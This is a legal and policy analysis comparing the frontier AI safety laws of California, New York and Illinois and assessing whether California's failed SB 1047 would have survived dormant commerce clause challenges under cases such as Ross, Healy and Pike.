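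The three laws use the same definitions, often word for word, as shown by the full texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the amended New York act printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,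 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The core duties also match. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a dangerous model, but none of the three laws does.

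They differ in the following ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
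| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Territorial scope | Not stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Not stated in general; filing duty covers activity in Illinois |

In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must reach the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

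A developer that offers its model nationwide should expect to comply with all three laws, despite their differences in territorial scope. New York's clause settles a question that California left to its courts, but almost any model on general sale will be "deployed" partly in New York.

A company can comply with all three laws using one set of practices. If it reports incidents within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. Hiring an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in New York, and the whistleblower protections that two states require are lawful in the third. The laws duplicate some work and require different paperwork, but they don't contradict each other, and the costs look like those in the table's first row. The evidence so far comes only from reading the laws, because New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January and nobody has yet had to comply with all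 three.

Penalties add up across states, even though most of the compliance work does not. If a large developer published a misleading statement about its framework, each state's attorney general could sue, and the maximum penalties would total $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. Those sums are modest for companies of this size, but they would grow with every state that copied the provision.

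Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes a common template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the Illinois act as adding to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions can be true, because the first two firms are describing the laws' core duties, and Illinois adds an audit.

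### Why the laws converged, and whether they will stay close

The two states' laws were less alike at first. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes what New York gave up. The original RAISE Act was much like SB 1047: it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, required yearly audits, prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. Most of the amendments brought it into line with California's enacted law.

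California had already weakened its own bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments meant to answer opponents, including the removal of audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The states therefore agreed partly by requiring less. Disclosure duties are easy to combine because a document published for one state is available to all of them. A ban on unreasonable risk would be harder, even if every state used the same words, because courts in California and New York might disagree about which risks were unreasonable. The record since 2025 is good evidence about transparency laws but weaker evidence about what would have happened if twenty states had copied SB 1047.

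Illinois legislators, by contrast, generally chose the stricter version where California and New York differed, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes. They also added the audit requirement. The bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If later states do the same, one protocol will still satisfy every state, but it will have to meet a higher standard each time.

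CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state, international and company rules, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more moderate ones had become law. When its analysis ended in June 2026, frontier bills were also pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, though only Michigan's would require audits. If Michigan set its own standards for auditors, its audits could push developers toward the table's middle row. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and New York's new office can write further reporting rules without new legislation.

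Opponents therefore predicted uncertainty better than they predicted the other three problems. Some of that uncertainty comes from the White House, which has urged Congress to displace state AI laws. As a result, developers are preparing for New York's and Illinois's rules without knowing how long they will last.

### How SB 53 handles overlapping rules

California's lawmakers tried to prevent overlapping rules within their own state. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, cannot add its own rules on the subject. Illinois went further and made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

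An opponent might fairly ask why a patchwork of city laws is intolerable if a patchwork of state laws is fine. The best answer is that California passed its own law before it displaced the cities' laws. A federal law that imposed real duties could displace California's on the same grounds.

SB 53 also lets a developer meet the state's duty to report critical safety incidents by declaring that it will follow a designated federal standard. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates California law, and the Attorney General can sue.

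The arrangement covers only incident reporting. A developer would still have to publish its framework and its report on each new model, and the act states that its duties add to those under other laws. But SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and align them with federal ones where that is consistent with the act's purposes. This should help keep the state and federal rules from diverging.

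New York has nearly the same provision, except that a developer must send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for more of its act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

### OpenAI's request for a broader exemption

Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI sent him a recommendation titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The European code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI itself would have qualified almost immediately.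 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had already announced its intention to sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI.

Lehane's main reason was to avoid duplication and inconsistency. He added that national bodies could carry out tests that "a state simply cannot do", because they required sensitive information and expertise in national security. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing in the state much harder to build.

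In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds (2025) replied that OpenAI had confused harmonization with substitution. Governments that harmonize their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one set of rules counts as compliance with another, so the second government loses its independent authority. The blogger agreed that a consistent federal framework would be better than a patchwork, but pointed out that none existed, so OpenAI's proposal would have replaced public duties with voluntary commitments.

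The criticism is strongest against the federal half of the proposal. A company can let CAISI test its models for dangerous capabilities without promising to publish a safety framework, report incidents to public authorities or protect employees who raise concerns. CAISI's findings may be secret, and California could not enforce the agreement. The exemption would remove very little duplication, because the agreement and the state law require different things.

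The European half is more defensible. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and CSIS found that the European rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law. A developer that fully complied with them would already be doing much of what SB 53 requires. But Lehane asked California to reward developers for signing the code, without requiring proof that they had kept its promises. If a developer broke them, Californians would have had to rely on officials in Brussels to act.

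SB 53, as signed, moved only slightly toward OpenAI's position. It accepts federal standards for one duty, requires them to be at least roughly as strict as California's, and keeps the state's power to penalize a company that fails to meet them. This is much closer to what the blogger called harmonization.

The broader idea came up again in Illinois. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one Pritzker signed, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified by agreeing to the European requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The act that became law contains no such shield.

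The unsuccessful Illinois bill would have counted a developer as compliant if it met another state's substantially similar safety framework. The bill's critics might have kept that provision. None of the three enacted laws recognizes compliance in another state, so if Michigan or any other state adopts an audit requirement, a developer has no guarantee that one audit will be enough.

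## The constitutional limit on regulating conduct in other states

The expense of complying with a patchwork of state laws does not by itself make those laws unconstitutional. But some opponents of state AI laws also argue that the Constitution forbids one state to control how a developer in another state builds its models. They rely mainly on the dormant commerce clause, an implied limit on state laws. SB 1047 never became law, so no court ruled on it, but earlier and later cases give a fairly good idea of which parts would have survived a constitutional challenge.

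### Where the limit comes from

The commerce clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, but it doesn't explicitly forbid the states to do anything. Courts inferred a prohibition partly from the way states obstructed one another's trade under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the example of New York, which charged fees to ships passing through its waters.

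The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading modern case, traces the doctrine to *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). In *Gibbons*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a state's health and quarantine laws could considerably affect trade elsewhere, but he also saw merit in the argument that the commerce clause barred some state laws by implication. By 1880 the Court had held that a state could not build up its own businesses by burdening those of other states, even where Congress had passed no law. Several justices have since argued that this rule should rest on another part of the Constitution, such as the ban on state import duties.

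Lawyers usually divide the doctrine into three rules. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under the rule against extraterritoriality, it may not control commerce entirely outside its borders. Under a test called Pike balancing, its laws may not place a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds their local benefits.

### Discrimination

Courts decide most cases under the rule against discrimination, which the Court has called the "very core" of the doctrine. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court refused to enforce a New York law that barred the sale of milk from other states unless the farmers had received New York's minimum price. The law worked like a tariff because it kept out-of-state farmers with lower costs from undercutting New York's farmers.

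SB 1047 applied the same thresholds, duties and penalties to a developer in Seattle as to one in San Francisco. Courts also look at a neutral law's practical effects for signs of a protectionist purpose, but this bill's burdens would have fallen largely on California companies. Most of the American companies that could have trained a covered model in 2024 had their headquarters in the state, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill.

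In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) warned that large in-state companies might capture state AI lawmaking and use it against out-of-state challengers. But they accepted that the rule against discrimination has limited significance for AI, because few proposals explicitly treat out-of-state companies worse. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) defended most state AI laws but thought that a state would probably lose in court if it burdened outside developers while exempting its own.

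### Extraterritoriality before 2023

In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois law that required anyone making a takeover offer for certain companies to register it with the state, and let officials block offers they considered unfair. The law could apply even if no shareholder who received the offer lived in Illinois. Four justices concluded that Illinois was directly regulating sales of shares between people outside the state. A majority instead struck the law down because of its burden on commerce, so the four justices' reasoning never became binding.

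The Court stated the rule much more broadly in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighboring states, so a brewer that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts had to consider Connecticut law first. The Court struck the law down, writing that a state could not apply its laws to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". The test was whether the law's practical effect was to control conduct elsewhere, and judges also had to consider what would happen if every state passed a similar law.

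The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, twice used *Healy* to limit California's reach. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), artists sued two auction houses and eBay under a California law that gave artists a royalty of 5 percent of the price when their work was resold. The law applied if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. The judges imagined a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The Californian would owe the royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the friend had no connection with California. The court struck down the part of the law that covered sales in other states and kept the rest. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting in part, thought California could require its own residents to pay artists a share of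 the proceeds.

The Ninth Circuit's *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018) concerned California's general requirement that medical waste be incinerated. The state had no incinerator that could treat Daniels Sharpsmart's waste. The company shipped about 320,000 pounds of it from Fresno to Kentucky and Indiana, which allowed cheaper methods, and California imposed a $618,000 penalty. The court upheld an order that stopped California from enforcing its rule in those states. Daniels had a California permit and the waste came from California, but the judges held that "some nexus to a state" did not justify regulating transactions wholly outside it. They distinguished earlier cases in which the court had upheld California's rules for products that companies bring into the state.

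### The pork case

In November 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It banned the sale of whole pork in California if the meat came from breeding pigs that had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall first on out-of-state companies. Two farm groups sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent, and said that some processors would need large investments to keep compliant meat separate. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers.

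The farm groups asked the U.S. Supreme Court to apply an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban on any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. They took the rule from *Healy*, *Baldwin* and a 1986 case about liquor prices. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said that all three cases had involved protectionism and that the farm groups were reading the opinions' broad language out of context. He wrote that many state laws, maybe most, influence behavior elsewhere. For example, a state's income tax may lead people to move, and its environmental laws may affect where companies build factories. All nine justices agreed that no such automatic rule existed, although four would have let the farm groups continue with a separate claim about burdens.

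*Ross* left several limits in place. States still may not tie the in-state price of goods to prices charged elsewhere, as Connecticut did. The Court did not overrule *Edgar*, but described it as a case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. It also recognized territorial limits from other parts of the Constitution, including the due process clause. For example, a state may not prosecute someone from another state for an act elsewhere that was not meant to cause harm in the prosecuting state and did not cause any there. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* notes that there is "little consensus" on which part of the Constitution these limits come from.

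Critics of state regulation accept that the decision weakened their legal position. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) calls the Court's recent record a "significant retreat" from policing state laws that reach beyond the state's own borders.

Courts have not entirely abandoned the limit. Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs delivered to consumers in the state. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit blocked the state from enforcing the ban against manufacturers that sold to wholesalers elsewhere. Minnesota argued that *Ross* had ended this kind of challenge, but the court held that a challenger need not show discrimination if the law controls "the price of wholly out-of-state transactions". The full court declined to rehear the case in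 August 2025, according to Georgetown Law's docket. The ruling does not bind courts in California, and it is about prices, which SB 1047 did not regulate.

### SB 1047's duties, one by one

Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of pork produced by keeping sows in crates, but it does not punish a farmer in Iowa for using the crates. SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several safety duties long before any sale, "before beginning to initially train a covered model". These duties would have applied wherever the training took place, even if nobody in California ever used the model. If a company in Seattle had started training without a safety protocol, California's Attorney General could have sought an injunction before there was a finished model to sell.

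Most of SB 1047's requirements would have been constitutional as applied to a San Francisco company. Its staff in California would have written the protocol and decided how to test a model, and a state may regulate conduct within its borders. The company's best argument would have been against regulating physical security at a data center in Texas, since *Sam Francis* held that California could not regulate a sale in New York just because the seller lived in California.

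If the Seattle company sells the model in California, it has a connection with the state that the people in *Edgar* lacked, and the model could injure Californians. Daniels also had a connection with California and still won, but the Ninth Circuit found no sign that disposing of the waste in Kentucky and Indiana had any effect in California. The state could have argued that a model sold to Californians was different. The law here is unsettled, but the state would probably have had the better argument, because *Ross* weakened the broad reading of *Healy* that the Ninth Circuit had relied on.

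California's case would have been weak if the Seattle company did business in the state but never offered the model there. Wiener, the bill's author, told Lofgren that the duties depended on "doing business in California". That basis would have covered such a model, but it was weaker than the law needed, because a company's sale of office software in Fresno has nothing to do with an unreleased model in Seattle. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Arnold & Porter memo for the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, concludes that doing some business in a state may not be enough for the state to regulate outside work that has only minimal effects there.

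The same distinction applies to the bill's other duties, as the table shows.

| Duty | Safest application | Most doubtful application |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for safety before training | A developer whose staff plan the work in California | A Seattle model that nobody offers in California |
| Assess the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | A release to Californians | A release only to customers in other states |
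| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Theft of a model that Californians use | Theft of a model that exists only in Washington |
| Identify large computing customers | A data center in California | A Texas data center with a Houston customer |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees in California | Employees in Seattle |

The annual audit would have stood or fallen with the duties that the auditor was checking.

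The rule for computing clusters was the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. SB 1047 would have required an operator to learn who its large customers were and how they paid, record the internet addresses they used, keep its compliance records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's computing. The bill did not require the operator, the customer or the machines to have any link to California. The rule could therefore have covered a Texas company renting computers to a Houston company, which is very close to what the four justices objected to in *Edgar*. Even after *Ross*, a court would probably have refused to apply the rule to such a rental.

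The Attorney General's fines could also have raised a problem, because the bill calculated them as a percentage of the training run's cost, wherever the run took place. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. California could have defended a fine for harm to Californians much more easily than one for how a company trained its model in Texas.

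### A condition on California releases

The ban on risky releases had no territorial limit either. Read literally, it would have stopped a Seattle company from releasing a dangerous model to hospitals in Ohio. The legislature could have avoided this by banning only releases to users in California, and after *Ross* that version would very likely have survived an extraterritoriality challenge.

The legislature could even have kept many of the training duties by allowing developers to offer a model in California only if they had followed a safety protocol while training it. Proposition 12 similarly makes the sale of pork in the state depend on how farmers elsewhere housed their sows. A Seattle company would have had the same practical reason to write a protocol as under SB 1047, but California would have been regulating its own market.

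A condition on release would have given up some of the protection that supporters wanted, because it would not have covered a model stolen during training or one that its developer used only internally. California could have covered those risks for developers based there by adding a second rule for work done in the state. Together, the two rules would have missed mainly the internal models of companies based elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act takes roughly this approach by covering models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

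Open-weight models are a harder case because a developer cannot post a file for the public in Nevada and keep it out of California. A condition on releases to Californians would in practice apply to the release everywhere. *Ross* suggests that this practical effect is not enough to make the law invalid. A developer could answer that it had only posted a file in Washington and that other people had brought it into California, much as wholesalers carried drugs into Minnesota. Arnold & Porter was unsure whether that argument would work against a law that does not regulate prices.

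### What the severability clause would have saved

SB 1047 provided that if a court held one provision or application invalid, the rest would remain in force. Similar language in California's art royalty law helped save half of that law in *Sam Francis*. The Ninth Circuit followed California's test, under which a court starts with a presumption in favor of severance and then checks three conditions. Removing the invalid part must leave the text coherent, the remainder must work on its own, and the legislature must have been likely to pass the remainder by itself.

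The art law was easy to divide because the judges could delete a separate phrase, "the seller resides in California or." SB 1047 had no phrase that a court could have deleted to limit the act to California. But its severability clause expressly covered applications, so a court could have barred the state from applying the act to particular conduct elsewhere. A court might first have used California's presumption against extraterritoriality to read the act more narrowly and avoid the constitutional question.

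If a court had instead struck down the training duties for everyone, the rest of the act would have worked, but badly. The ban on risky releases makes sense by itself, but other parts, including the test of reasonable care, relied partly on the safety protocol that a developer had to write before training.

Lawmakers might also not have voted for a version confined to work done in California, since Wiener had defended the bill's broad reach as fair to California companies. A ruling that also kept the duties for models sold in California would have avoided most of this problem. A successful challenge would therefore most likely have left a narrower law that still bound OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

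### The argument over later state laws

The debate over this doctrine became much more prominent in 2025, after SB 1047 had failed. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote about newer bills, including the original RAISE Act, which closely resembled SB 1047. Bullock and the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* responded to a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The two sides disagree about the facts as well as the law.

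Perault and Ramaswamy argued that some state bills would bind a developer in Washington State that never does business in the regulating state. The Harvard essay answers that state AI laws "do not purport to regulate conduct occurring wholly outside the state". SB 1047 would have bound such a developer, at least on its text. Perault and Ramaswamy also objected that a law is suspect if it covers companies based on what they spend on training elsewhere. This objection is weaker, because the Court upheld Proposition 12, which also depends on facts in other states.

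Perault, Ramaswamy and Frazier all wanted to leave the development of models to Congress and harmful uses to the states. The case law instead depends on where conduct happens, though their division may be sensible. Conduct in California includes training a model in San Francisco but not using one in Ohio. In a memo for opponents of state regulation, Arnold & Porter described states as being on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. The memo's example of a vulnerable law is one in which North Dakota regulates development everywhere. Most of the companies that SB 1047 would have covered were in California, so the constitutional objection was weaker there than it would have been in almost any other state.

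The two sides also disagree about whether companies can adapt their products to each state. Frazier distinguished the pork case by saying that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's, and that no laboratory can afford 50 training runs. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than "pork bellies" are. The Harvard essay replies that online companies can now locate their users and change their services state by state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on online material partly because publishers could not tell where their readers were. The essay argues that judges no longer see the internet as a place where users cannot be located, and cites *Free Speech Coalition v.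 Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages.

The essay is right about access to a model, though *Paxton* was a free speech case and did not settle the commerce question. Frazier is right that a company cannot divide one training run among the states. But under SB 1047, a company could have used one protocol, one set of security measures and one round of tests for the whole country. It would have needed separate training runs only if another state had demanded something incompatible. The farm groups in *Ross* also said that separating their product by state would be difficult and expensive, and the Court did not accept this as a reason to revive the automatic rule.

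Bullock called the commerce clause argument against the best-known state AI laws "legally dubious". He read *Ross* to mean that a state law is generally valid unless it purposefully discriminates. That reading probably predicts the outcome for laws like SB 53, but it oversimplifies the doctrine. It leaves out what the Court preserved from *Edgar*, and the Eighth Circuit has since struck down a state's control of prices outside its borders without finding discrimination. SB 1047's rules for training and computing clusters were more vulnerable to the commerce clause argument than the transparency laws he had in mind.

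Frazier made the broadest claim, telling Congress that the regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government, even where it has not acted, because the states are equal and none may steer national affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court has rarely held that the commerce clause by itself bars states from regulating a whole field, and has done so only where differing rules would impede the flow of goods, as with trucks and trains. In July 2026, *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) proposed a new name for the principle he finds in more than a century of the Court's decisions. Under it, some state laws would offend "the spirit of the Constitution" by cutting off access to important technology. Justice Gorsuch took a different view of national problems in a part of his *Ross* opinion that only two other justices joined, telling pork producers who wanted a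 uniform rule to ask Congress for one.

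## Weighing burdens on national commerce against local benefits

Pike balancing, the third rule of the dormant commerce clause, compares a state law's burden on interstate commerce with its local benefits. A law can fail this test even if it treats every company alike and stays within the state's territorial limits. The test fits a common complaint about SB 1047, that it would have imposed costs on the whole country for little gain in safety. Perault and Ramaswamy made the same complaint about newer state bills, whose costs they said "far outweigh local benefits".

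### From trains to cantaloupes

The test takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church, a farming company, grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona. It had no packing shed there, so it trucked its 1966 and 1967 crops in bulk to its sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to stop sending melons out of the state unless it packed them first, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Complying would have required a $200,000 packing shed that the company did not otherwise need. Arizona wanted buyers to know where these excellent melons were grown, which would help the reputation of the state's other growers. The Supreme Court held that this interest was too slight to justify the expense.

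The Court's general rule is that an evenhanded law that serves a legitimate local interest is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could have served it as well with less effect on other states.

The rule drew on older cases, many of them about transport. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down a law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. Railroads could not easily add and remove cars at the border, so Arizona's limit often governed the length of passenger trains from Los Angeles to El Paso. It cost two railroads about $1 million a year. Arizona defended the limit as a safety measure, but shorter trains meant running more of them, which led to more accidents.

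The Supreme Court also ruled against Illinois in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), which concerned a state law requiring trucks to have curved mudguards. Almost every other state allowed straight ones, and Arkansas required them. The new mudguards cost as little as $30 per vehicle, but changing them at the border took two to four hours and could be dangerous.

These cases are closer to the argument about AI than *Pike* is. A developer serves every state with the same model, much as a railroad runs the same train through several states. But the rules in Illinois and Arkansas contradicted each other, and the three enacted frontier safety laws do not. The states' safety claims had also failed at trial. In *Ross*, the 2023 pork case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated laws about the means of transport as a special category, noting that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." A developer would say that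 a model is more like a train, because so many other businesses rely on it. That might persuade some judges, but most of what a model produces is an ordinary service that its developer sells.

### How the justices divided in *Ross*

The farm groups in *Ross* argued that even if no automatic rule barred Proposition 12, it was invalid because its burdens outweighed its benefits. They lost this claim by five votes to four, and the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. The lower courts had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the justices decided only whether the complaint described a valid claim.

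The justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh a cost in dollars against a benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs. They also disagreed about whether the farm groups had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must do before a court weighs the burden against the local benefits.

| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the complaint allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
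|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the Ninth Circuit |

Six justices thought courts could weigh a law's burdens on commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the farm groups had alleged a substantial burden. The groups needed five justices to agree on both points, but only four did.

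Gorsuch quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who had compared this kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Gorsuch thought voters and legislators should make such choices. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that judges often weigh unlike things, such as a patient's privacy and the state's interest in removing a bullet as evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with Roberts that judges can make such comparisons, but did not think the groups had shown enough harm to commerce as a whole.

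Roberts and the other three dissenters would have told the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the burden was plausibly excessive. They would not have struck down Proposition 12 themselves, and California might still have won.

The justices also disagreed about what they had decided. Five joined a passage placing the pork producers' claim "well outside Pike's heartland", which covers laws that hide a protectionist purpose or regulate interstate transport. Sotomayor, one of the five, wrote separately that a claim outside the heartland could still succeed. Gorsuch said the outcome depended equally on both reasons for rejecting the claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought that only the finding of no substantial burden was controlling, and that a better-drafted complaint against a similar law might survive.

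A challenger to SB 1047 might have won a fifth vote for a hearing from Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She thought the costs of Proposition 12 were substantial but could not be compared with a moral objection to cruelty. SB 1047 was meant to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts weighed against cost in the train and truck cases, so she might have been willing to weigh its benefits against its burdens. But California would also have had a much weightier interest on its side than it had in defending Proposition 12.

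### What the bill would have cost

The farm groups in *Ross* estimated that Proposition 12 would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital. These figures are a rough benchmark for SB 1047's burden on national commerce.

Suppose a developer spent $10 million on the safety protocol, the tests and the annual audit. That would add 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, about the same proportion as for pork. It would add only 1 percent to a $1 billion run, because the cost of writing a protocol or hiring an auditor does not rise in proportion to the cost of computing. Both percentages overstate the burden, since a developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the computing that serves customers. If five companies had trained covered models, the total would have been $50 million a year. The $10 million is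 an invented figure, and a developer that had to rebuild its security against theft might have spent far more. A court would have counted only the spending the bill required beyond what developers already paid for testing and security.

A challenge to SB 1047 would probably have started in a federal court in California, where Ninth Circuit precedent applies. In the pork case, the Ninth Circuit had held that higher compliance costs, "without more", are not a significant burden on interstate commerce. Roberts criticized how the judges had applied this rule, but he also distinguished compliance costs from wider harm to the market. To satisfy either the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court, a developer would have needed to show more than its own compliance costs.

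A challenger could have pointed to delay. In *Bibb*, the Court counted lost time separately from the price of the mudguards. If a developer held back a national release for two weeks to finish the assessment that California required, customers in Ohio would wait too. For a model that would earn $500 million in its first year, two weeks is worth about $19 million. Most of that revenue would arrive later, but some would be lost for good if competitors overtook the model within months. Developers already test models before release, so the relevant delay is the extra time that the bill would have required. If the tests found a real danger, delaying the release would have served the bill's purpose.

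The loss of open releases would have been a more serious burden, though it would not appear in any compliance budget. A developer worried about liability for modified copies might have kept its weights private, and users in every state would have lost a free model they could run and alter on their own machines.

California would probably have answered with *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state, and since it had no oil producers of its own, the whole burden fell on outside companies. The Court upheld the law because the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their "methods of operation". Publishing weights is arguably a method of operation, and if a company had stopped, open-weight developers below SB 1047's thresholds could have taken its place, though not with models as capable.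 A developer might reasonably have argued that the most capable open-weight models were a separate market, and that California could have closed it to everyone in the country. That argument would have depended on evidence that developers would have stopped releasing weights.

SB 1047's successors avoided much of the problem. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that three later state bills departed from its most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. The three states with frontier laws rely mainly on disclosure. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A challenger to SB 1047 could have cited such laws to show that California had a less burdensome option. But that argument works only if the alternative would protect people equally well, and publishing a safety framework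 does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Whether a court can count a catastrophe that may never happen

California would have had to show some local benefit, although nobody had suffered the kind of harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But the test considers "putative," or supposed, benefits, so a state does not have to prove in advance that its law will work.

The law on uncertain dangers also favors states. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Court upheld Maine's ban on importing live baitfish, which might have carried parasites into the state's waters. It did so even though the ban openly discriminated against outside sellers and therefore had to meet a much stricter test than *Pike*. The Court held that a state could guard against poorly understood environmental risks even if they might prove negligible. The farm groups in *Ross* conceded a similar point about "imperfectly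 understood" health risks from goods sold in a state.

A small chance of catastrophe therefore counts for something, but it is much harder to say how much. Suppose that SB 1047 would have cut the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 Americans by 1 in 1,000. US transportation officials value a life at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the expected benefit is:

10,000 deaths × $13 million × 1/1,000 = $130 million a year

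That is more than twice the $50 million in compliance costs assumed above. If the bill had cut the chance by only 1 in 10,000, the benefit would have been $13 million, about a quarter of the cost. Gorsuch worried that burdens and benefits were of different kinds. Here a judge could have expressed both in dollars but would still have been guessing, because no expert witness could have said with any confidence which estimate of the benefit was right.

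A court would probably have favored California. The challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, and a court that cannot tell how large the benefit is should find it hard to reach that conclusion. But a state could defend almost any burden by describing a terrible enough disaster, so a careful judge would have wanted evidence that the danger was plausible and that the protocol, tests and audit would have reduced it.

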